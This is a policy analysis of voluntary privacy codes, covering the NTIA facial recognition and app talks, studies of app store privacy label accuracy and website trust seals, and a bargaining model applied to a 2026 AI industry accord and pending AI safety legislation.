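The NTIA said it was disappointed, but that the process had made good progress and it would keep holding meetings for the substantial number of participants who wanted to continue. NetChoice hoped the groups would return but said their absence "won't stop us" (Lever, 2015, *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech*). Bedoya replied that a process without consumer groups was not multistakeholder.

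The threat to leave had worked better in 2012, when consumer groups in the app talks used it to get industry briefings. In 2015 they wanted a limit on what companies could do, and when they left, industry lost only some of the result's legitimacy.

At the next meeting, on July 28, 2015, participants considered two drafts, both from trade associations. NTIA's agenda still listed a "single draft code of conduct" as the goal. NetChoice's draft, *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*, was closer to a code than the other because it stated what a company had to do to be "in compliance." It would have given people "meaningful control" over some sharing of their face data and a chance to challenge a company's decision to deny them access based on that data.

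The other draft was IBIA's *Discussion Draft Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Biometric Use* (2015), a revision of the association's 2014 text. The final document took most of its title from this draft, along with the sentence that lets each company decide how to implement the guidelines. Recommendations, the weaker form, had therefore been proposed before the consumer groups walked out. NTIA's page on the talks lists no decision to abandon an enforceable code.

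IBIA's draft also contained protections that did not survive.

| Subject | IBIA's drafts, August 2014 and July 2015 | Final text, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State why the data is captured and use it only for that | Describe foreseeable purposes, or give examples |
| Access | Let people request a record of the data held on them | Explain how to review data, if the company allows it |
| Errors | Keep data accurate and provide a way to correct it | Explain how to correct data, if the company allows it |
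| Security | Encrypt data in storage and in transit | Maintain reasonable safeguards |
| Audits | Keep audit logs and have independent audits | No recommendation |
| Consent to identification | Depends on the application | No recommendation |

Participants met only twice more, on March 29 and June 15, 2016. A marked-up draft from that March, NTIA's *Discussion Draft Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, no longer mentions audits. In one comment on the draft, the Consumer Technology Association asked to delete a section, apparently a clause on collecting only necessary data, because it preferred restrictions on uses to restrictions on data. The final text does not include the clause.

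The association did not always push for weaker terms in its comments. Participants adopted the firmer security clause it proposed, but not its suggestion to replace people's "control" over sharing with "consent."

### What the 2016 text recommends

At the last meeting, a group of participants agreed on NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. The document never uses the word "must". In nine places, companies are "encouraged" to do something, and the main text uses "should" for only two recommendations, on the contents of privacy disclosures and on security.

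The text encourages companies to publish a policy on face data, to post a notice where they use face recognition on premises they control, and to give consumers a way to contact them. It also encourages companies, before they use the technology, to "consider" factors including whether people enroll voluntarily, what risks they face and whether the data may affect their access to jobs, credit, housing or health care. It does not recommend any particular decision, so a company that considered involuntary enrollment and chose it would have followed the recommendation.

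The only clause that limits use encourages companies that identify people to let those people control whether their face templates are shared with an "unaffiliated third party" that doesn't already have the data. A company under the same ownership does not count as a third party, so the clause doesn't cover sharing with it. The Consumer Federation of America had objected to the same gap in the app code three years earlier.

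The clause on data quality is weaker than its heading suggests. It encourages companies to maintain the "integrity" of face data, but a footnote defines integrity as assurance that the company creating the data is trusted. The March draft had referred to accuracy and completeness. Accuracy matters to anyone a system mistakes for someone else, and participants had planned to discuss such errors in June 2015.

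The exclusions are broad:

- counting visitors, or estimating their age and gender, without identifying them;
- photographs and recordings of faces, as opposed to the templates that companies make from them;
- data from which a company has reasonably removed identifying details, by a method it chooses;
- law enforcement, national security, intelligence and military uses;
- "security applications," which include preventing shoplifting, fraud and other malicious or criminal activity.

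The last exclusion settled the question of fraud and theft prevention entirely in industry's favor, and it covers much of what worried consumer groups about face recognition in shops. *Push for facial recognition privacy standards hits roadblock* (Flaherty, 2015) described a FaceFirst product that alerted retail staff when a known shoplifter or one of the shop's "best customers" arrived. Under the 2016 text, the recommendations would apply to the alerts about good customers but not to those about suspected thieves, who have more to lose from a false match.

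Suppose a company called Glance rents space for cameras above a public street, matches passers-by against photos from social networks, and sells their names to nearby shops. Glance can publish a policy and a contact address, secure its face templates and consider the risks. The advice on posting notices arguably doesn't apply, because Glance doesn't control the street. The advice on sharing arguably doesn't apply either, because Glance sells names and keeps the templates. Glance could therefore follow every recommendation and still identify everyone who walks past, which the consumer groups' base minimum would have ruled out.

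The FTC would also have little to enforce. Even if Glance publicly promised to follow the document, it would not clearly break that promise by ignoring a practice the document only encourages. The security clause comes closest to a duty, but it calls only for "reasonable" safeguards appropriate to the company's size and activities.

### What each side said about the result

Several of the groups that had left, joined by two others, criticized the recommendations on the day the talks ended. In U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), they wrote that the recommendations were "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'" and that under them "consumers have no say." The Center for Democracy and Technology separately said that companies should at a minimum notify people and ask permission. Biometric Update quoted that criticism but still called the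 document a code in its headline, *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct*.

Supporters defended the practices partly for their flexibility. According to the text, detailed rules are impractical for a technology with uses as different as social media, unlocking accounts and controlling access to buildings. Mark MacCarthy of the Software & Information Industry Association said the practices would help protect privacy as the technology and its business models changed. *Statement of Carl Szabo, Senior Policy Counsel, NetChoice* called them "rules of the road" and a foundation for further work.

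The flexibility argument has some merit, since a rule that suits a photo album may not suit a casino. But participants had collected examples of different uses in early 2014 and could have written separate advice for each. Szabo also said the result proved that "stakeholders from different worlds" could agree, which is hard to accept because the organizations praising it were all trade associations.

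The NTIA called the document the "first ever nationwide guidance" on responsible commercial use of facial recognition, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. But the FTC had proposed its own best practices in 2012, as the law firm Mintz's *Recognizable Faces Disappear from Facial Recognition Meetings* noted. The two trade publications quoted supporters of the new text, but none of the quoted statements named a company that would follow it.

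### Did the walkout expose a weak process or weaken the text?

Writing for the Consumer Federation of America, Grant (2015) argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA* that the process was "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their business. If she was right, the groups lost little by leaving. A critic of the walkout could reply that only these groups were pushing for a stronger text and that their departure let industry write what it liked.

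The evidence on consent favors Grant. Industry refused both versions of the rule while all nine advocates were still taking part, so the walkout cannot have caused the refusal. The advocates also don't seem to have been looking for an excuse to leave. The ACLU had said in 2014 that no voluntary code could fully protect people without legislation, but it and EFF had supported the modest app code. The Center for Democracy and Technology was helping to draft the drone practices within three months of leaving the face recognition talks.

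The critic has a better case on the lesser protections. IBIA's own drafts recommended audits, encryption and access to records both before and shortly after consumer groups left. All three disappeared over the next ten months. The consumer groups might have saved some of them by staying, since participants in the app talks strengthened several disclosure duties during the last weeks of drafting.

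The drone practices also support this view. They call for consent before operators use personal data in job or credit decisions. The face recognition text, which participants finished four weeks later, only encourages companies to consider whether they may use face data that way. The Consumer Technology Association backed both documents, but a consumer group helped write only the drone practices. This comparison is suggestive at best, because few drone operators were likely to screen job applicants, so the rule may not have required them to change anything.

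The trade associations' correspondence between June 2015 and May 2016 could show whether the consumer groups might have won these protections by staying. If members had planned to drop the audits before the walkout, the groups lost little by leaving. If negotiators had permission to offer audits or access rights in exchange for the groups' support, the groups gave up a real chance to secure them. It would also help to compare these talks with others on face recognition in which consumer groups stayed to the end, but the NTIA ran only one set.

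The talks show that open meetings and persistent advocates are not enough to secure even a narrow limit, and that companies may refuse to promise what they already do. Google and Microsoft asked their own users for permission throughout the talks but would not commit to continuing, so the weak text was a poor guide to how either company behaved at the time. This case can't show whether the same companies would have refused under a credible threat of legislation.

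## Tests of whether privacy notices and seals told people the truth

The app code was supposed to work through customer choice. On the day of the vote, the ACLU's *Giving Consumers Essential Transparency on Apps* (2013) described the code's goal as competition among apps. People can often choose between several weather or news apps, so a standard notice could make privacy a reason to pick one. This works only if the notice is true and users understand it.

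Researchers tested how well users understood a draft of the code. Few companies adopted the code, so the best evidence on truthfulness comes from the privacy labels that Apple and Google later required and the seals that certified websites as trustworthy.

### Whether users understood the app code's categories

*Is Your Inseam a Biometric?* (Balebako, Shay and Cranor, 2014) reports a May 2013 study in which 791 Americans sorted examples into the categories of the April draft. The Carnegie Mellon researchers recruited them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about ten fictional apps, many of them modeled on real ones. A fitness app, for example, recorded steps, sleep, weight and body fat, and told sports and health companies when the user reached a goal. Participants then chose a category for each kind of data and each recipient, or answered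 "none of the above" or "not sure." Of the participants, 375 saw the code's definitions and 416 saw only the category names.

The researchers could not mark answers right or wrong because the negotiators had never settled what each category covered. Instead, they measured agreement, and counted an item as commonly understood if more than 60 percent of participants put it in the same category. Of the 52 items, 23 did not meet that threshold. Four of the negotiators took the same survey.

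| Item | Most common answer among users who saw definitions | The four negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| GPS location | Location (94%) | All chose location |
| State agency | Government entities (94%) | All chose government entities |
| Inseam | Biometrics (69%) | Two chose biometrics |
| Hours slept | Biometrics (40%) | All chose health |
| Apple iCloud | Operating systems and platforms (38%) | Two chose this, two chose none |
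| Car insurance company | Consumer data resellers (36%) | All chose none |

Definitions sometimes helped. Of the users who saw them, 69 percent called an inseam measurement biometric, compared with 46 percent of those who didn't. But for a list of watched videos, agreement fell from 70 to 52 percent when users saw the definitions, perhaps because the word "video" appeared under a different category.

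Four negotiators are too few for statistics, but their disagreements matter because they had helped shape the draft. The draft defined biometrics as "information about your body" and health data as information "used to measure health or wellness." Body weight fits both definitions, so an honest developer could fill in the notice carefully and still give many users the wrong idea. The FTC would also have had trouble proving that a company chose the wrong category when the drafters could not agree on which was right.

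The categories also left out user names, phone identifiers and Social Security numbers. Participants still seldom answered "none of the above," which suggested to the researchers that people assumed the list was complete. If Drizzle, the weather app firm, had sent a phone's identifier to an advertiser, its notice could have left that out, and users might have concluded that Drizzle didn't collect it.

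The survey probably overstates how well people would have understood real notices, since participants read a full description of each app. But Balebako and colleagues didn't test finished notices or other wordings, so we can't tell from their results whether better categories were available.

The researchers published their results on July 17, 2013, eight days before the final vote. Negotiators discussed them, but by then it was too late to change much. Some had already opposed user tests because agreeing on the wording had been so hard. Negotiators also disagreed about what a good result would be. Some app developers' representatives thought a notice had failed if it discouraged people from using an app, while some privacy advocates wanted it to do that. The final code separated phone logs from browser history, but it kept "information about your body" as the definition of biometrics, according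 to TrustArc. The study cost less than $1,000, not counting the students' time, so negotiators could have afforded one much earlier.

### Whether app store labels matched what apps did

Apple has required privacy labels for new apps and updates since December 2020, and Google has required them since July 2022. A developer fills in a form about the data its app collects, and the store shows the answers on the app's page. The labels are similar to the app code's short notice, but a developer that wants to be in the store can't decline to provide one. They therefore show how accurately developers describe their own data collection when low adoption is no longer a problem.

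In practice, neither Apple's nor Google's app store required privacy labels to be accurate. When Apple's labels launched, Apple noted in fine print that the information "has not been verified by Apple," according to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021). Google also relies on developers to report truthfully.

Researchers can check an app's privacy label by running the app, recording what it sends and looking for data the developer did not declare. Koch (2022) did this with iPhone apps from the German store, and *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) did it with popular free Android apps. The newest such study, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), covers apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. The security company NowSecure reported another test in BetaNews' *Mobile apps expose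 sensitive data and create privacy risks*.

| Test | Apps | How researchers ran them | Apps with undeclared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch | 1,687 iPhone apps | Opened but not used | At least 16% |
| BetaNews, on NowSecure | iPhone apps in a sample of 50,000 apps | Not stated | 35% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 4,000 Android apps, September 2023 | Five minutes of automated use | 44% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | Up to 20 minutes of automated use | 58% |

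These rates do not form a trend, because the teams tested different apps and looked for different things. Koch's rate is low partly because an app sends less data when nobody interacts with it. The Vision Pro rate is high partly because it counts omissions not only from the label but also from the app's privacy policy or a file that developers submit for Apple's review. The clearest label errors in that study were in 64 apps, a fifth of the total, that sent data their developers had expressly said they did not collect. Apple reproduced the findings. Only 10 of the 119 developers the researchers contacted had replied, and four of those disputed how the researchers had classified the data or what the app had sent.

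Arkalakis and colleagues also reported a much higher figure, 81 percent, which includes apps that read personal or device data through the phone's software without declaring it, whether or not the data left the phone. Google asks developers to declare only data that leaves the phone, and it exempts some transfers, such as those to service providers or those that users have agreed to. The 81 percent therefore measures how much users were not told, rather than how many developers broke Google's rules. Even some of the 44 percent may have had a valid exemption.

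Other researchers compare labels with privacy policies, which takes less work and produces some of the highest rates of mismatch. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch for 53 percent of 7,770 popular Android games and 61 percent of 1,711 other apps. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) found at least one mismatch in over 90 percent of 6,051 Android apps. These studies are better evidence of confusing disclosure than of false labels, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the label or the policy is wrong. Many developers also use one broad policy for several games, and Khatun and colleagues read a vague line such as "we may share your information" as covering everything the app collects.

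### Why developers got their labels wrong

Software that developers had taken from advertising or analytics firms accounted for 59 percent of the undeclared access to data in the Android study. In interviews for *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), iPhone developers said they could see little of what such software does. The app code would have excused a company for data sharing it neither authorized nor knew about, so some of these errors might not have breached the code.

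Ignorance of other firms' software can't explain the remaining 41 percent, which came from the apps' own code. Google wrote the rules, yet 47 of the 99 Google apps that the Android researchers could test had undeclared data, none of it from outside software.

Developers also have a reason to report too little. Research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found that disclosing sensitive data on a label reduces demand for the app, and many developers told Alsahdi and colleagues that they valued labels as marketing. Competition, which the ACLU had hoped would reward privacy, can instead reward a label that makes an app look private. But Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found in *Unpacking Privacy Labels* that Android developers over-reported as well as under-reported, which looks more like confusion than deceit. None of these measurements can show which of the two explains a particular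 app's errors.

Developers rarely fixed their errors. Of the Android apps with undeclared data in March 2023, only 81 had corrected their privacy labels by June, and 3,282 still had the same problems. Fewer than 6 percent of 926,240 iPhone apps changed their labels over about four years. Some of the unchanged labels were presumably accurate, but an outsider can't tell which.

### Whether trust seals identified trustworthy websites

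A certifier could in principle solve this problem by checking companies before vouching for them. TRUSTe, which later helped draft the app code, sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. In 1999, the FTC endorsed such programs as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) compared sites that held the seal in January 2006 with other popular sites. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form, counted the messages that address received, installed the programs it found, and scanned them for spyware.

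| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about 23 would have been. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Seeing it should therefore have made a user slightly more suspicious, although nearly 95 percent of the sites that displayed it were trustworthy.

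Edelman attributed the result to adverse selection, the tendency of the least trustworthy sites to seek a seal. This can arise when companies know how trustworthy they are, customers don't, and the certifier doesn't check closely enough to tell good applicants from bad. A seal does little for a site people already trust but more for a dubious one, which pays no more to qualify if the certifier is lax. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week.

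TRUSTe had little incentive to be strict because it earned fees from the sites it certified. It relied mainly on those sites' assessments of themselves. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The FTC later brought a case against TRUSTe.

The seal's early reputation may have helped attract worse members. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 on the list in January 2006. The 3.4 percent is lower than the 5.4 percent in the main comparison because it covers all members, not only popular sites. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed they had behaved as they did in 2006.

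The main result held when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The measure is more open to criticism, because TRUSTe did not prohibit heavy emailing or advertising software, so a site could follow all of TRUSTe's rules and still fail the tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The study is therefore strong evidence that the seal misled people, but not that its holders broke their promises to TRUSTe.

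TRUSTe (2006) answered an earlier version of Edelman's study by saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, since certification might have improved sites that were still worse than average afterwards. Edelman compared different sites with one another, not the same sites before and after certification, so the study can't show whether certification made a difference.

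BBBOnLine, a program run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and had better results. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1 percent) were untrustworthy, though that number is too small to rule out luck. The program had issued just 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants. This suggests that anyone running a voluntary badge program must choose between close checks, which limit how many companies join, and loose checks, which let in companies that should not have the badge.

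### From describing conduct to limiting it

Self-description should work fairly well for app store privacy labels, because the forms are standard, the store can remove an app, and an outsider with a phone and some software can test the answers. Developers still left out a great deal, so schemes with vaguer questions and no outside access deserve less trust, including AI companies' reports on their own safety tests when nobody else can examine the model. Someone has to check the answers, and the company has to face consequences when they are wrong. A badge alone is not enough. In the Android study, 9 of 27 apps whose developers had paid for an independent security review still had undeclared data, because the reviewers did not have to verify the label.

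Adverse selection is most likely where obscure companies can easily gain credibility by joining, so it is less of a worry for the 2026 accord, whose six signers were already famous. The TRUSTe result will be more relevant if smaller developers later join to reassure customers and no one checks them.

The error rates are much weaker evidence about promises to hold back. A developer can mislabel data because it doesn't understand an advertising firm's software, but an AI company that has promised to delay a dangerous model will usually know whether it has released it. Such a promise is harder to break by accident than a promise to describe every flow of data, and easier to keep without trying. Keeping it can also cost far more money. No one in these studies had promised to give up revenue, so the 44 percent and 58 percent rates are not estimates of how often companies break expensive commitments.

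## Bargaining theory of why companies accept or refuse strict codes

In the NTIA talks, companies accepted heavily qualified advice and duties to describe what they did with data, but refused a firm limit on face recognition. *When the Default Is No Penalty* (Kaminski, 2016) attributes this to what companies faced if talks failed.

A penalty default is a rule that applies if the parties reach no agreement and is unpleasant enough that at least one of them prefers to agree. Suppose a statute barred apps from selling location data unless they followed an approved code. Drizzle, the weather app firm, would then want a code, and it would tell the negotiators what it knew about the location trade to get one it could accept. In the NTIA talks, Drizzle could have rejected every draft and kept selling the data.

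Kaminski argued that the NTIA struggled to get companies to participate and share their expertise because there was so little federal privacy law and enforcement. The problem was worst for new technologies, which the NTIA had chosen to work on. Kaminski added that companies may have seen the talks themselves as producing penalties. That fits how the codes worked, since the FTC could enforce a code only against companies that had adopted it.

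The idea of a penalty default comes from contract law. Maskin examined whether such rules have any theoretical justification in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*. Eric Posner claimed that contract law contains no penalty defaults, and Ian Ayres replied that it does contain them and should. Their dispute is about the rules that fill gaps in private contracts, while Kaminski's use of the idea needs only the simpler premise that companies concede more when failing to reach an agreement would hurt them.

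### The choice as an inequality

In simplified form, a company accepts a code if

c < p × L + r

where c is what the code would cost the company, p is the chance that failed talks bring a law, L is what that law would cost the company, and r is the loss of reputation from refusing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a code would cost Drizzle $200,000 in lost sales of location data, a privacy law would cost it $1 million, and refusing the code would cost it $30,000 in lost customers.

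| | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a law (p × L) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss of reputation (r) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost of refusing | $80,000 | $530,000 |
| Cost of the code (c) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Drizzle's choice | Refuse | Accept |

Drizzle would accept the strict code once p reaches 17 percent. Below that, it would still accept a cheaper one. At 5 percent, for example, it would agree to a short notice that cost $50,000 to write and display. A weak threat can therefore still lead to an agreement, but it limits how much the agreement can require of companies.

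Strictly, p should be how much refusing raises the chance of a law. If Congress were certain to pass the same law whatever happened in the talks, Drizzle couldn't avoid the cost by accepting a code, so the law would give it no reason to accept.

### Why one company may refuse even when the threat is serious

Rubinstein and Hirsch (2012), two law professors, warned the NTIA about free riders before the app talks began. Companies that already followed their industry's own code had reason to stay out and let others sign, because they could expect consumer groups to demand stricter terms. So did companies that followed no code, because they had made no promise for the FTC to enforce. Rubinstein and Hirsch also thought many companies would regard the gain in consumer trust, one of the White House's main inducements, as speculative or marginal.

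The inequality shows how this can make a strong threat ineffective. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a law if the talks fail, but Drizzle's refusal alone raises the chance of a law by only one percentage point. Refusing then costs Drizzle $10,000 in added legal risk and $30,000 in reputation, far less than the $200,000 cost of the code. If every small app maker reasons the same way, the talks fail and they all face the 50 percent chance of a law.

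A law that applies only to companies without a code solves this problem, because each company then bears the consequences of its own refusal. The White House's proposed legislation worked this way. Rubinstein and Hirsch thought the FTC could achieve something similar without Congress by treating the White House's seven privacy principles as enforceable right away, mainly through its power over unfair practices. A company that followed a negotiated code would know it was safe from such enforcement. They acknowledged that this would depart from the FTC's practice, since it had long based cases on only three of the seven.

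They also wanted the FTC to enforce promises that companies had already made. Several thousand companies had signed the US-EU Safe Harbor Agreement on personal data since 2000, but the FTC had only recently announced its first case against one for violating it. A company that already faced enforcement would have less to lose by signing a new code. Enforcing existing promises therefore lowers c in the inequality, while enforcing the seven principles makes refusing less attractive.

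Free riding should be a smaller problem among the leading AI companies. Only six signed the 2026 accord, so the public would have noticed if one had refused, and a single refusal might have prevented the agreement. Smaller developers can still stay out without attracting much attention.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) presents a more hopeful result from a game-theoretical model of AI developers. In the model, voluntary commitments backed by sanctions produced socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario, whereas punishing all unsafe behavior sometimes did harm. The app code was a commitment of this kind, but few companies adopted it, so the result is unlikely to apply to real companies unless they have a reason to commit.

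### How a walkout can raise or lower the threat

Consumer groups could not pass a law, but they could try to change p by leaving the talks. A walkout raises p if legislators have the votes to act and take it as proof that voluntary rules have failed. Eggerton reported that the groups that left the face recognition talks wanted officials to reconsider the whole multistakeholder process.

A walkout can also lower p. The remaining participants can finish a text without opposition, and officials can then present it as progress and a reason to wait. The 2015 walkout carried this risk because the NTIA kept holding meetings and later praised the result.

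The groups also left at a bad time. The administration had proposed privacy legislation, but Next TV's *Stakeholders to Vet Biometric Best Practices* called that a "tough ask" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if a walkout had doubled p from 5 to 10 percent in the Drizzle example, the cost of refusing would have risen from $80,000 to $130,000, still well below the cost of the code.

Threatening to leave can work better than leaving, because companies can still prevent the walkout by conceding something. Once the groups have left, a concession helps only if it brings them back. This may partly explain why the threat worked in the app talks, though the briefings that companies conceded also required very little of them.

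### Whether voluntary codes displace laws or prepare for them

Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy wanted agency rulemaking to replace the NTIA talks and thought it was time to legislate, according to Next TV's *CDD: Drop Multistakeholder Model and Legislate Privacy*. Critics of voluntary codes often worry that legislators will treat a code as a substitute for a law.

According to the bargaining theory, companies often accept strict codes to replace or avoid regulation. Rubinstein and Hirsch recommended that the NTIA learn from environmental covenants. Governments in Europe and Japan negotiate these agreements with polluting industries, sometimes with environmental groups taking part. A covenant replaces an existing rule or heads off a threatened one. Industry gets more flexibility, and the government hopes for faster improvement than a rule would bring.

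Whether the public gains from such a trade depends on how likely a law was without it. A weak code displaces little when p is 5 percent, because a law was unlikely anyway, but when p is 50 percent the public gives up an even chance of a law and should expect a strict code in return. The worst case is a weak code that companies agree to while p is low and then cite years later to argue against a law that an accident or an election has made possible.

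Defenders of voluntary rules object to comparing those rules with an ideal law. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, called private standards for AI a "second-best" option that does better than regulation does in practice. Like the White House and TechFreedom before them, they stressed that voluntary rules can adapt quickly. They added that standards can apply across borders and that companies can learn which of several competing standards works best.

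Mueller and Yoo conceded that standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the bodies that write them, but they thought good institutional design could manage both problems. Their argument is strongest for organizations with established rules on participation and voting, so it gives less support to a one-page accord that companies sign at the White House.

Voluntary practice can also become law. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would write some existing programs into statute, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Republican Senator Thom Tillis described a similar path on the day of the accord, when he spoke of finding out which self-imposed rules the industry could operate within. If legislators learn from a code what is workable, the code can raise p while lowering L, because the eventual law would require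 what companies already do. The simple inequality omits this effect because it treats a law only as something for companies to avoid.

Remarks from the same day also support the worry about displacement. Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws "over time." If Congress passes a law that goes beyond what the signers already do, that would be evidence against displacement.

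### Whether the privacy talks followed the size of the threat

In early 2015, the Obama administration published a draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act, which would have supplied the missing legislative backstop. Congress never passed it. The NTIA was still complaining about "the lack of a strong, unified national approach to privacy" in its *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Regarding Commercial Surveillance ANPR*, filed in an FTC proceeding that began in 2022.

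If the theory is right, companies should have accepted only cheap terms in all three sets of talks.

| Talks | Threat of a federal privacy law | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, 2012–13 | Weak | Tell users what data an app collects and shares | Code of conduct with few known adopters |
| Face recognition, 2014–16 | Weak, even after the 2015 draft | Get consent before identifying people | Refusal, then recommendations |
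| Drones, 2015–16 | Weak, even after the 2015 draft | Give notice, and limit some uses of data | Recommendations with many qualifiers |

The results fit this prediction. In March 2012, before these results, Rubinstein and Hirsch wrote that there was no credible threat of stricter regulation in the short term because it was an election year, and that this might not change because Congress had failed to pass even narrow bills on spyware and data breaches. The 2015 draft bill made little visible difference. Industry refused the consent rules a few months after it was published, which suggests that a bill without the votes to pass doesn't raise p by much.

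But the threat was weak in all three NTIA talks, so they can't show whether a stronger one would have produced stricter codes. The talks differed mainly in how burdensome the proposed terms were for companies. Testing the theory requires a comparison with cases where the threat was credible. Rubinstein and Hirsch offer one, writing that US companies had historically been far more willing to commit to privacy codes under a credible threat.

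Industry's refusal of the narrow face recognition rule is harder to explain with this theory. For a company with no plans to identify strangers on the street, c was close to zero, so even a small loss of reputation from refusing should have been enough to make it accept. Companies already had to get consent in Illinois and Texas, whose laws covered about one in eight Americans, according to a researcher quoted by The Intercept (2015). Those laws applied whether or not the talks failed, so they didn't make refusing any worse for companies, but they should have reduced what companies would lose by accepting a consent rule.

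Companies may have considered other drawbacks, such as the risk of FTC enforcement or of later demands for broader consent rules. Kaminski's suggestion that they saw the process itself as a penalty would fit this explanation. So would the Direct Marketing Association's request after the app talks, which Next TV's *DMA: Industry Should Draft Any Future Voluntary Privacy Codes* reports, that companies be free to take part or stay out without pressure from the NTIA. But anyone can make the inequality fit a refusal by adding drawbacks afterwards. Company documents from 2015 that mentioned these drawbacks would be much better evidence.

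### The threat of federal AI legislation in 2026

President Trump's opposition to new rules lowers p. In September 2026, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

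The threat from Congress rose and fell within three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Those powers would have made L large for a company about to release a model.

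*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut." On September 29, the day the companies signed the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote on the bill would have to wait until after the election. This deadlock lowered p just as the companies were deciding what to sign.

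Later that day, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to:

- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
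- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws." His objection lowered p in the short term because it showed that the committee's chairman would not let the bill through quickly. The Senate never voted on the bill, so his objection does not show that it lacked a majority. Cruz also said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

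Other developments raise p. Republican senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory national security tests before companies deploy frontier models. In October, Democrats proposed a change to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Smith noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). A serious accident could raise p much faster, and Democratic senator Brian Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if one happened before the election.

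The president's veto limits how much the election can change. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation but saw the veto as an opening for a lighter law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so until Trump leaves office in January 2029, a mild law that he would sign is more likely than a strict one, unless an accident changes his mind or produces that majority. The threat of a mild law is weak because L is small.

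On this theory, companies in September 2026 should have signed only commitments that were easy for them to meet. The accord fits, since its signers already followed several of its practices. But a weak legislative threat can't explain everything AI companies did that month. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau and colleagues. The pause could reflect a large r, since the public was growing more skeptical of AI, or it could reflect fear of an accident, which the inequality leaves out.

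### How overriding state laws would change the bargain

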